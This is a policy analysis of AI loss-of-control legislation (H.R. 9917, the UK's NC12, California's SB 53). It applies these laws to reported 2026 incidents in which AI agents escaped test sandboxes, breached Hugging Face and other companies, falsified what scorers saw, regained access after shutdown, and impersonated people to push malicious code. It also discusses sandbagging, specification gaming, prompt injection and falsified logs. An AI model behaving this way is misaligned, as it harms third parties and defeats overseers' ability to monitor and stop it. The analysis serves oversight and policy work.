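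Companies know best what they intended their systems to do, but after an accident they have reasons to slant their accounts. A written specification of intended behaviour, dated before the incident, would be more reliable. Some developers already publish one, and Congress could require every covered company to file one. It might show whether a developer ever wanted its model to disable a safety system, though it could not list all the goals that thousands of operators might set. The bill's four examples are easier to prove than its general test, since investigators can often tell from records whether a system changed a setting or opened the files containing its weights.

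### Two tests without intention

NC12 would apply regardless of anyone's intention. Under the text published by UK Parliament, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that there is a security or operational compromise of one or more "relevant network and information systems", that the use or operation of an AI system in a data centre caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise poses a *catastrophic risk*. This means that the compromise is reasonably likely to cause or contribute to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, a significant weakening of national security, defence or intelligence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

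Under NC12, the AI system may play its part "whether through autonomous or non-autonomous means". The minister would therefore not have to decide whether an agent acted alone, followed a criminal's orders or failed, which avoids nearly all the difficulties with goals. Because it covers all these cases, NC12 is not really a law about loss of control. It mentions systems that could "escape human oversight" only in a list of possible causes of emergencies, on which the minister would report to Parliament every six months.

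"Contributed to" is a very loose test of causation. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airports, banks and doctors' surgeries. If an AI coding tool had helped write that update, its operation would have contributed to the kind of compromise that NC12 describes. A minister could have ordered the tool shut down, even though this would not have repaired the computers.

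In another respect, NC12 is narrow, because it applies only if a network is already compromised. A system helping someone design a pathogen could threaten thousands of lives without compromising any network, and the minister would have no power to stop it.

SB 53 applies when there is a *critical safety incident*. According to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI laws, three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: unauthorised access to, or alteration or removal of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; and "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The fourth, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic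 risk".

*Catastrophic risk* has a different meaning here from the one in NC12. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
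- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

California's legislators amended SB 53 to narrow some categories of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The bill does not define loss of control, but its injury requirement partly makes up for this by excluding most trivial cases. A single broken wrist would meet the requirement, which is a far lower threshold than the ten deaths in H.R. 9917. But if a model copied its own weights to a server abroad and hurt nobody, the developer would not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer. H.R. 9917 lists the same event as an example of a loss of control.

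SB 53 leads only to reports, yet its trigger is narrower than that of H.R. 9917, which could take a product off the market. It should be the other way round, because a report is a small burden on a company, so a law that requires only reports can have a wide trigger.

### Behaviour during tests

H.R. 9917 excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teamers try to make a system misbehave, so without the exclusion every successful test could be a covered incident, and companies would have a reason to test less.

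The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that uses adversarial methods in a controlled environment and simulates real-world conditions. If a system escapes that environment during a trial, the red-teaming has arguably ended, because the environment is no longer controlled. The company could answer that the trial was still "other structured testing", since the bill does not define structured testing or require a controlled environment for it.

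CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* objects that the exclusion leaves out the events that prompted lawmakers to act. However, Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first disclosed its breach on 16 July, three days after the date on the draft. The drafters therefore cannot have been responding to that disclosure when they wrote the exclusion. But Lieu and Moran kept the exclusion in the version they introduced a week later, after OpenAI had identified its models' involvement.

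The exclusion also makes the clause on concealment much weaker. A system has the most reason to hide a dangerous capability during testing for it, because the developer may use the result to decide whether to release the system. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test *sandbagging*. A system that did this would be concealing a capability, but it would not cause a covered incident because the concealment would happen during structured testing.

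SB 53 has a narrower exclusion, which covers only deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception, so sandbagging on one to get past the developer's controls could count as a critical safety incident if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Congress could copy this approach without discouraging red-teaming, since the misbehaviour that testers were trying to provoke would still be exempt.

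### Which systems and companies

H.R. 9917 sets a $100 million threshold for computing power, measured at American cloud prices, as well as conditions for the company. The company must run the system, or a product that incorporates it, and offer it to third parties through a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts purely personal, academic or non-commercial uses.

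SB 53 measures computing power in operations instead of dollars. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ of them, including later fine-tuning. The two thresholds are currently of similar size, but a dollar threshold moves with prices. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours ≈ $139 million

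A model of that size would exceed the threshold in H.R. 9917. If the rent fell to $1 an hour, the same training would cost $69 million and the model would be below the threshold. The bill does not specify whether the Secretary should use the price at the time of training or today.

H.R. 9917's revenue condition could delay coverage of new models, because the revenue must come from "such technology". If this means a particular model, the bill would not apply to a model released in March 2027 until January 2028, because the model earned nothing in 2026. Its developer may already have replaced it by then. The Secretary could avoid this by treating successive models as one technology. SB 53 also has a $500 million threshold, but it counts all of the company's revenue and affects only some duties. Every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents,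 including those involving models it uses only internally. H.R. 9917 does not cover a model that the developer has never offered to anyone else, and it probably does not cover a company that only publishes weights for others to download.

In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, reads the bill as aimed at frontier developers and "the initial systems builders", not the many businesses that use their products. She considers its reach broader than that of the AI safety laws states have passed, although few companies would meet the revenue condition. The bill would cover a software company that earned $600 million from an assistant built on another firm's model. That company could cut off its own customers, but only the other firm could stop the model everywhere.

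CyberScoop calls revenue and computing power poor proxies for how dangerous a rogue agent is. This is a fair point about emergencies, because a cheap model that controls a city's water can do more harm than an expensive one that writes advertisements. NC12 has no size threshold, and its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a spam filter. Its test is whether a substantial number of people in Britain, or the providers of essential services, have access to the system. But a company has to know in advance whether it must build and maintain an off switch, and it can check its computing bill and revenue more easily than it can estimate how dangerous its system is.

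The thresholds in H.R. 9917 may not last long, because CISA would revise them every year. The first revision would be due within 90 days of enactment, and each time CISA would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the systems' capabilities and how developers release the weights. CyberScoop complains that this gives CISA too much discretion over what counts as a frontier AI risk. The discretion is wide, but CISA could not change the definitions of a covered incident or a loss-of-control scenario. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a new definition of an advanced system would take effect only if Congress approved it. In California, a state department recommends changes and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

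### Five invented cases

In the cases below, the model is above every size threshold, its developer sells access to it and meets the revenue condition, and nobody is testing it.

| Case | H.R. 9917: covered incident? | NC12: emergency? | SB 53: critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An electricity supplier scores an agent on how many complaints it closes. The agent closes them without answering. | Probably, as an unintended goal | No | No |
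| Hidden text on a web page makes a water company's agent cut off a city's supply for a day. Nobody is hurt. | Yes | Yes | No |
| A gang builds the model into its own software and tells it to lock the computers of forty hospitals. It does so, causing $60 million of damage but no injuries. | Probably not, because the operator intended it | Yes | No |
| A bank's coding agent skips a safety check and writes in the log that it ran the check. The code works. | Yes, as concealment | No | Probably not |
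| A thief with a stolen password orders an agent that balances a power grid to shut down. The agent ignores the order and alerts the staff. | Probably not | No | No |

The electricity supplier's agent is an example of *specification gaming*, in which a system scores well on the measure it was given without achieving the measure's purpose. The supplier could hardly call this an emergency, because it chose the measure and can fix the problem by choosing another. H.R. 9917 is too broad here, unless a court reads the general test in light of the four examples. The case would be more serious if some of the complaints were about fallen power lines and somebody died. A developer in California would then have to decide, without a definition in SB 53, whether an agent that did well on a bad measure was out of control.

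The water company's agent has suffered a *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. This isn't loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition, because the attacker is controlling the agent. H.R. 9917 covers it anyway, since neither the developer nor the water company intended the agent's goal. This seems sensible, because officials need to stop the agent quickly whether its goal came from a web page or from its training. SB 53 is too narrow, because the developer need not tell the state even if a city goes without water for a day.

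The attack on the hospitals does more damage than the false log entry, but only the log entry is clearly a covered incident under H.R. 9917. Leaving out misuse makes sense if the bill is strictly about loss of control, and a developer that learned of the attack would probably suspend the gang's account without an order. The omission matters if the developer acts slowly or refuses to act. NC12 covers the attack because its application depends on the danger to essential services, regardless of who intended the harm.

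Whether the deception by the bank's agent should trigger a law depends on what the law then requires. A regulator would want to know about it, because an agent that falsifies one log may later falsify a more important one. But shutting down a model that thousands of other businesses use would be an overreaction. SB 53 probably doesn't cover the case, because the agent deceived the bank's monitor rather than the developer's. Even if the agent had deceived the developer, the developer would have to report it only if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. That condition is reasonable for a government order but too strict for a report.

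The power-grid agent falls outside the sabotage clause in H.R. 9917 because the thief's command was not a "lawful instruction". The example about subverting a shutdown mechanism doesn't include the word "lawful". The agent falls outside that example only if an example must also involve an unintended goal, since the operator intended the agent to keep the grid running. The outcome is right, but the word "lawful" gives developers a reason to build agents that judge whether a shutdown command is genuine, and such agents could mistakenly reject a command from their owner. A safer design would have separate software check commands and the agent obey any that pass. The thief's password would then have worked, and the grid would have needed a backup.

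Congress could remove many of these problems by dropping the general test about goals, keeping the listed examples of conduct, and adding a condition like NC12's that serious harm be reasonably likely. The Secretary could then stop the water company's agent before anyone was hurt. The unanswered complaints would no longer count, and the false log entry would lead only to a report. Congress would still have to decide openly whether to cover misuse such as the attack on the hospitals. The Secretary would have to forecast, probably within hours and largely from the company's own records, what harm a machine might do, rather than guess at its goal.

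## The incidents of 2026 tested against the definitions

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into third parties' computer systems while being tested on their hacking skills. None had permission to attack anyone outside the test. The best known of these incidents is the breach of Hugging Face. The sponsors of H.R. 9917 cited it when they introduced the bill, although the bill might not have applied to it.

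### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI tests its models to find out how much a hacker could do with them. One test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw and tells it to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a *flag*. OpenAI ran the test in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment without direct internet access, and turned off its usual safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company also sells, and an unusually persistent research model that it never meant to release. The research model did most of what followed.

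The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. Agents stuck on them began looking for other ways to pass. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the agents found they could leave one another messages on a shared internal service, and on 8 July they used the same service to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers.

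OpenAI (2026) said at first that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and concluded that the agents had done it mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges. The investigators' counts are approximate because they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

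On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were exposed online, and on 11 July agents began running their own commands on the company's servers. Within 13 hours they had expanded their access from a single server process to administrative control over several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 server processes, downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data, some of it into public datasets. The agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems, according to the company's timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

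Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company shut the agents out, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also used four accounts on four other services. Neither company reported injuries, or losses approaching the bill's $100 million threshold.

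When Hugging Face published its account, it did not know whose model had attacked it. Neither did OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving credentials for the shared service. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters that day. Investigators found stolen credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI made its own public disclosure on 21 July.

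OpenAI had missed several earlier chances. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents crashed the shared service with heavy traffic. Responders then discovered that agents had given themselves administrator rights, so they took the service offline, repaired it and let the tests resume on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet a day later. The managers who handled the crash had not understood that agents were coordinating through a message board.

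### Two readings of the testing exclusion

H.R. 9917 excludes events that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that a breach identical to the one at Hugging Face would not appear to trigger the new power. The bill's wording supports this reading. The agents entered Hugging Face's servers during an ExploitGym run, and most were still trying to pass it, so the run was arguably still structured testing even though they had left the sandbox. The sponsors also kept the exclusion after learning of the breach.

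The other reading is that activity stops counting as a test once it reaches systems the tester has no authority over. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and its servers were neither a controlled environment nor a simulation. The exclusion exists so that companies can provoke bad behaviour safely, and that purpose does not extend to exposing outsiders to it. Supporters of this reading could add that the sponsors presumably meant to cover the breach, since they introduced the bill in light of it, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu's office.

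The second reading would make a better law, but the first fits the text more naturally. A company ordered to shut down a profitable model would argue for the first, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to act without knowing which reading a court would accept. Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion once a system acts on anything belonging to someone who has not agreed to the test.

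The exclusion may not cover some of the early events, even on the reading that favours OpenAI. Agents first left messages for one another, and first got onto the internet, during training in May, and training is not obviously testing.

The bill has a second gap because it covers only systems that a company offers to third parties. OpenAI had kept the research model that led the attack for internal use, so the Secretary could not have ordered it shut down, however a court read the exclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which millions of people could use, was on sale and would probably qualify, so the Secretary might have had power over it. Its agents did less than the research model, though one ran commands on a Hugging Face server and others copied private data.

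Shutting down the public version of Sol would have been hard to justify. OpenAI later found that running models with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but it also reported no effect on its customers' data or service. Since an order must be proportionate, the Secretary could reasonably have demanded no more than an end to tests of Sol without safeguards.

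If the exclusion did not apply, the Secretary would still have to find that one of the four kinds of covered incident had occurred. A loss-of-control scenario requires an unintended goal, and most of the agents were arguably pursuing the intended goal of passing the test, though by means nobody wanted. But some stopped working on their own tasks to collect credentials and access for the group, which is an unintended goal even on a strict reading. One wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". A few agents refused to join, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. The bill is written for a system with one goal, but here hundreds of copies of the same models were pursuing different goals.

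Concealment would be another possible ground. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had made small falsifications to hide from the scorer which commands they had run. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw had altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. These findings are compatible because an agent can falsify its own view of a command without changing the company's copy. The Secretary would have to show that an automatic scorer is a "monitoring mechanism" and that a failed attempt to deceive one is concealment.

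The breach would not have been an emergency under NC12, the British amendment, because it did not threaten essential services, national security or large numbers of lives. California's SB 53 applies to unreleased models, but nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if the agents had deceived it in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents were mostly trying to deceive a scorer, so OpenAI could reasonably have argued for not reporting the breach, though one could also reasonably argue that models able to do this to Hugging Face could one day do much worse.

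### Whether OpenAI lost control

Under RAND's definition, OpenAI lost control, because human oversight failed to constrain autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended consequences. The EU code's definition probably fits as well, because under it control requires the ability to shut a model down reliably. OpenAI cut the agents off on 5 July, but they were back online three days later. On 19 July another internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access.

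The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts an incident as loss of control only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The breach does not meet that definition, since OpenAI ended the tests within about a day of learning what was happening. On Apollo's scale, the breach falls below the $1.4 billion threshold and is therefore a Deviation, in the same class as an agent that bought something without asking. The scale works badly here because Deviations are supposed to be easy to contain, and containing this one took two companies and outside investigators.

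OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that loss-of-control incidents are now possible, but does not call the breach itself one. That seems slightly too generous. For nearly two weeks in July, agents did things that nobody at OpenAI had authorised or knew about. But OpenAI could have shut the agents down at any point, and failed to because the people able to do it did not understand what they were seeing.

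There were limits to what a government order could have achieved. Officials could have prevented the breach by stopping the tests in late June or early July, but the evidence was inside OpenAI, whose staff had looked at some of it and decided to carry on. Between 13 and 19 July, Hugging Face and law enforcement knew about the attack but not which company to send an order to. At least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Representative Ted Lieu's office. But the tests had stopped by the time OpenAI made that disclosure.

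An order on 21 July could still have sped up the rest of the shutdown. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but it did not end the last training and inference with the main model until 25 July, and it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. There is no evidence that these versions did further damage in the meantime.

An outside decision about restarting would have been more useful. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July after fixing the flaws it had found, without realizing that the agents were cooperating. If the company had needed to satisfy an independent examiner first, someone might have asked how so many separate agents had come to attack the same service. H.R. 9917 could help with this in principle, since a shutdown order stays in force while a company asks for reconsideration. But the power to issue such an order is of little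 use if officials never hear about the first failure.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure how well agents can hack, and had run seven models on them a total of 122 times. Like OpenAI, it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, but it had also deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

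On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. They soon found that an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had offered malicious code to a real open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left public messages that later agents found and used.

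AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions in one run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm. The outcome was partly luck, as AISI more or less concedes. A maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it, and a member of the public who opened it was using an isolated machine as a precaution.

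AISI's mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules, and AISI had never told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Neither mistake fully explains what happened, because in other runs the agent behaved the same way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

H.R. 9917 fits this case even less well than it fits the breach of Hugging Face. AISI had included the internet in the test environment, so the agent did not escape from it. To avoid the exclusion, the Secretary would have to argue that the test ended when the agent approached a person who had not agreed to take part. The agent's goal also fits the bill poorly. By AISI's account, the agent was trying to complete its assigned task, so the attack was an unwanted step towards an intended goal. Mythos 5 would probably count as a covered system,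 because Anthropic offers it to customers.

Without the exclusion, the agent's effort to disguise its activity might seem to fall under the bill's concealment clause, but the agent was deceiving a project's maintainers, not a monitoring mechanism. SB 53 would not have required a report either, because nobody was injured and the agent was not trying to deceive the model's developer. NC12 would not have applied because the attack failed and put no essential service at risk. The British government had little need for a new power because it was running the test.

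For up to three days, AISI lost control of what its agents did, but it could still stop them. On Apollo's scale this is a Deviation, milder than OpenAI's. The US government could have stopped the runs by ordering Anthropic to suspend AISI's account, but AISI stopped them itself within an hour, faster than officials in another country could have understood the problem.

An order could have been useful later, to stop others from running Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and an open internet connection. The evidence for such an order was thin in July. AISI said in its first report that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examined why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack, but it came out on 23 October, almost three months after the incident and too late for a decision in the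 summer.

### What Anthropic and Meta found

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It looked through about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, which Anthropic made public on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

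All four incidents happened in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had configured the environment wrongly and the connection was live. Individual runs involved between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic describes what the models did in a later assessment:

- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
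- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic said these incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were part of the simulation. It has since withdrawn much of that explanation. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model read the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. The research model's restraint may also have been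 luck, since that model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

Anthropic then built a simulated test that could not be solved within its rules. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how well the lower figure predicts what they would do to a real target.

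OpenAI's agents left a controlled environment, but Anthropic's were never in one, because the connection was open from the start. On the narrow reading of the exclusion in H.R. 9917, Anthropic's runs were therefore not red-teaming, and whether the exclusion covered them would depend on a contractor's network settings rather than on anything the model did. The wide reading would exclude all four.

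The Opus 4.7 case is also hard to judge by a test based on intention. Anthropic wanted the model to attack a company with a certain name, and it did. The model knew the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. A human contractor who demolished the wrong house would be in serious trouble, but few people would say he had pursued a goal of his own. This distinction may not matter to the victim, who has lost its records either way.

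Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop these models and failed, so control was lost only in the weaker sense of RAND's definition, in which oversight does not constrain the system. All four cases are Deviations on Apollo's scale. In the Opus 4.6 case, the model tried to stop and had no way to, which is the reverse of the usual fear.

An emergency order could not have stopped the runs, because they ended before anyone knew they had gone wrong. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. A warning could have helped more. Anthropic identified the Mythos 5 incident on 24 July, the day before AISI's agents began their attacks with the same model. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. If a rule had required Anthropic to immediately alert everyone testing the model without safeguards, AISI might have closed its internet connection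 in time.

Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. A spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had let one of Meta's models reach the internet during a test, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter identifying the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioning Meta's safeguards. Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* repeats a report by The Information that the model also altered the victim's internal systems. Irregular told Reuters that the "exact same" problem with the test environment had come up before.

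On these facts, the definitions would apply to the Meta case much as they did to Anthropic's. The incident happened during a test, it was probably a Deviation, and the public accounts describe no failed attempt to stop the model. The accounts give too little detail to show whether the model had reason to think its target was real, or exactly how long it was active.

The common cause matters more for a government's response. A shutdown order to either Anthropic or Meta would have done nothing about the other company's test. The mistake was in an environment that Irregular had supplied to both, and Irregular is not the kind of company H.R. 9917 was written to cover. To prevent a repeat, officials would have had to trace the fault to Irregular and warn its other customers, but they might not have needed to shut down any model.

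## How a loss of control would be detected and proved

Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred, but would rarely have seen it happen. The evidence would start as records on private companies' computers, and someone at one of those companies would have to notice it, work out what it meant and tell the government. After the Hugging Face breach, this took more than a week, partly because Hugging Face and OpenAI held different pieces of the evidence.

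### What each party can see

The developer of a hosted model usually sees more of what the model does than anyone else. Its servers handle every request and reply, so it can record the operator's instructions, the model's written reasoning and each action the model proposes. It sees less of the consequences, because the program that carries out those actions often runs on a customer's computers. The developer might record a command to delete a folder, for example, without learning that the folder held a hospital's patient list. It can't monitor a copy that somebody else runs from published or stolen weights. Somani and colleagues raise this problem for open models, which people can use and modify with little oversight.

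They also found that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. Outside investigators see what a company agrees to show them. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the team that OpenAI invited in after the breach could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The team also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards worked. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. The limits therefore seem to have restricted what they could investigate more than what they could publish.

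Many developers and operators run their models on computers rented from cloud providers. A provider generally knows who pays for each machine, how hard the chips are working and how much data goes in and out. It might notice an account suddenly renting hundreds of extra chips, or a file the size of a large model's weights being sent to an unfamiliar address. But providers don't normally read their customers' data, so they could easily assume that an employee with urgent work had rented the chips when an agent had rented them for itself. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments improve information sharing, including the tracking of computing resources. Tracking would help most against a system that runs its own copy of a large model, which needs many chips, and less against an agent that sends requests to somebody else's model, which needs hardly any.

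The victim often notices first, as Hugging Face did, because it knows what should be happening on its own systems. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials that the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. A small-town water company probably could not do this. Even Hugging Face could not see the instructions that had started the intruding agents, because those were at OpenAI.

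Governments see what their police and intelligence agencies collect and what others send them. Their main advantage is that they can combine reports, since three victims who each report a minor break-in may not know that the same intruder was responsible. The draft from the U.S. House of Representatives would also let the Secretary subpoena documents and testimony. That power is useful once officials know which company to subpoena. Nobody outside OpenAI knew that until 20 July at the earliest.

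Employees can supply evidence that no log contains, such as an account of an argument over whether to continue a test after a warning. Somani and colleagues recommend official channels for such disclosures and protection for the people who make them. California's SB 53 includes some protection, but the July draft of H.R. 9917 has none. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) examines the California provisions.

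The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and worrying capabilities. The institute found few details of how the companies use the agreement.

### Seven warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a list of warning signs of a loss of control. It borrowed the method from intelligence agencies, which during the Cold War listed what an enemy would do before attacking, such as massing troops, and then watched for it. In the institute's terms, an *indicator* is a behaviour that could signal progress towards a loss of control, and an *indication* is documented evidence that a system has behaved that way.

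| Indicator | What the system does | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues misaligned goals while appearing to cooperate | Missing or inconsistent reasoning, invented explanations |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to get round human control | Behaviour that varies with how easily the user is influenced |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs through lies or omissions | Different answers in tests and in real use |
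| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Concealed errors, resistance to being switched off |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, tools or human help beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections, permission requests or data transfers |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal that worked in training but is the wrong one | Good results in training, harmful results in new situations |
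| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less safe after release | Unlogged changes to the model, declining truthfulness |

The comparison with troop movements is imperfect. An army can hardly invade without moving soldiers, and satellites can photograph them. An AI system might fail badly without first showing any of these signs, and most of them would appear only in a company's own records. Several also have innocent explanations. Coding agents often ask for extra permissions, usually because the task needs them. The list is more useful for deciding where to look than for proving that anyone has lost control. It is also just one proposal, and Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that experts did not agree on the best warning signs.

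The institute combines the indicators into its warning levels. Level 3 includes cases where two or more indicators occur together. For level 4, "severe", the institute lists widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, but does not make clear whether all of these are necessary. Its first example is the coding agent that wiped a company's live database in 2025, then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the original data. The institute counts this as deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming. If three indicators are enough for level 4, this incident alone justified a severe warning for the world. If widespread incidents are also required, a far worse event at a single company might not reach level 4.

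The Hugging Face breach is just as hard to assign to a level. It arose in a controlled evaluation, which suggests level 1, but it involved several indicators and harmed a real company, which suggests level 4. A government that wanted to attach legal consequences to the levels would have to rewrite them first. The institute claims only that the levels would help people plan, and it warns that by level 4 the systems may already be in wide use.

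Somani and colleagues' advice on escalation is more practical. They recommend that developers decide in advance who must hear about each kind of event, and rehearse the procedure regularly. At OpenAI, different teams saw the agents' message board, their network scans and the crash of the shared service. If a rule had sent all such reports to one person, that person might have seen the connection in early July.

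### Who was directing the agent

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". This was correct, but it did not establish whether anyone had intended the attack. A criminal can give an agent a one-sentence instruction and leave it to carry out every step. The victim's logs would look much the same whether or not someone had ordered the attack, with thousands of actions at all hours and faster than any person could type.

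The difference could decide whether an order was lawful, because H.R. 9917 probably does not cover a goal that the system's operator intended. To tell the two apart, investigators need to see the instruction the system was given. If the developer hosts the model, the instruction should be in its logs, but someone has to find the right session among millions. OpenAI made the connection through stolen credentials in its agents' files, which Hugging Face could match against its own list. If the attacker runs a copy of the weights, the only record may be on the attacker's machine.

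An instruction can also be inconclusive. Suppose a manager tells an agent to "find out what our competitor will charge next year", and the agent breaks into the competitor's network. The manager may or may not have hoped for this. A prompt injection may also have redirected the agent, and the web page that contained it may since have changed.

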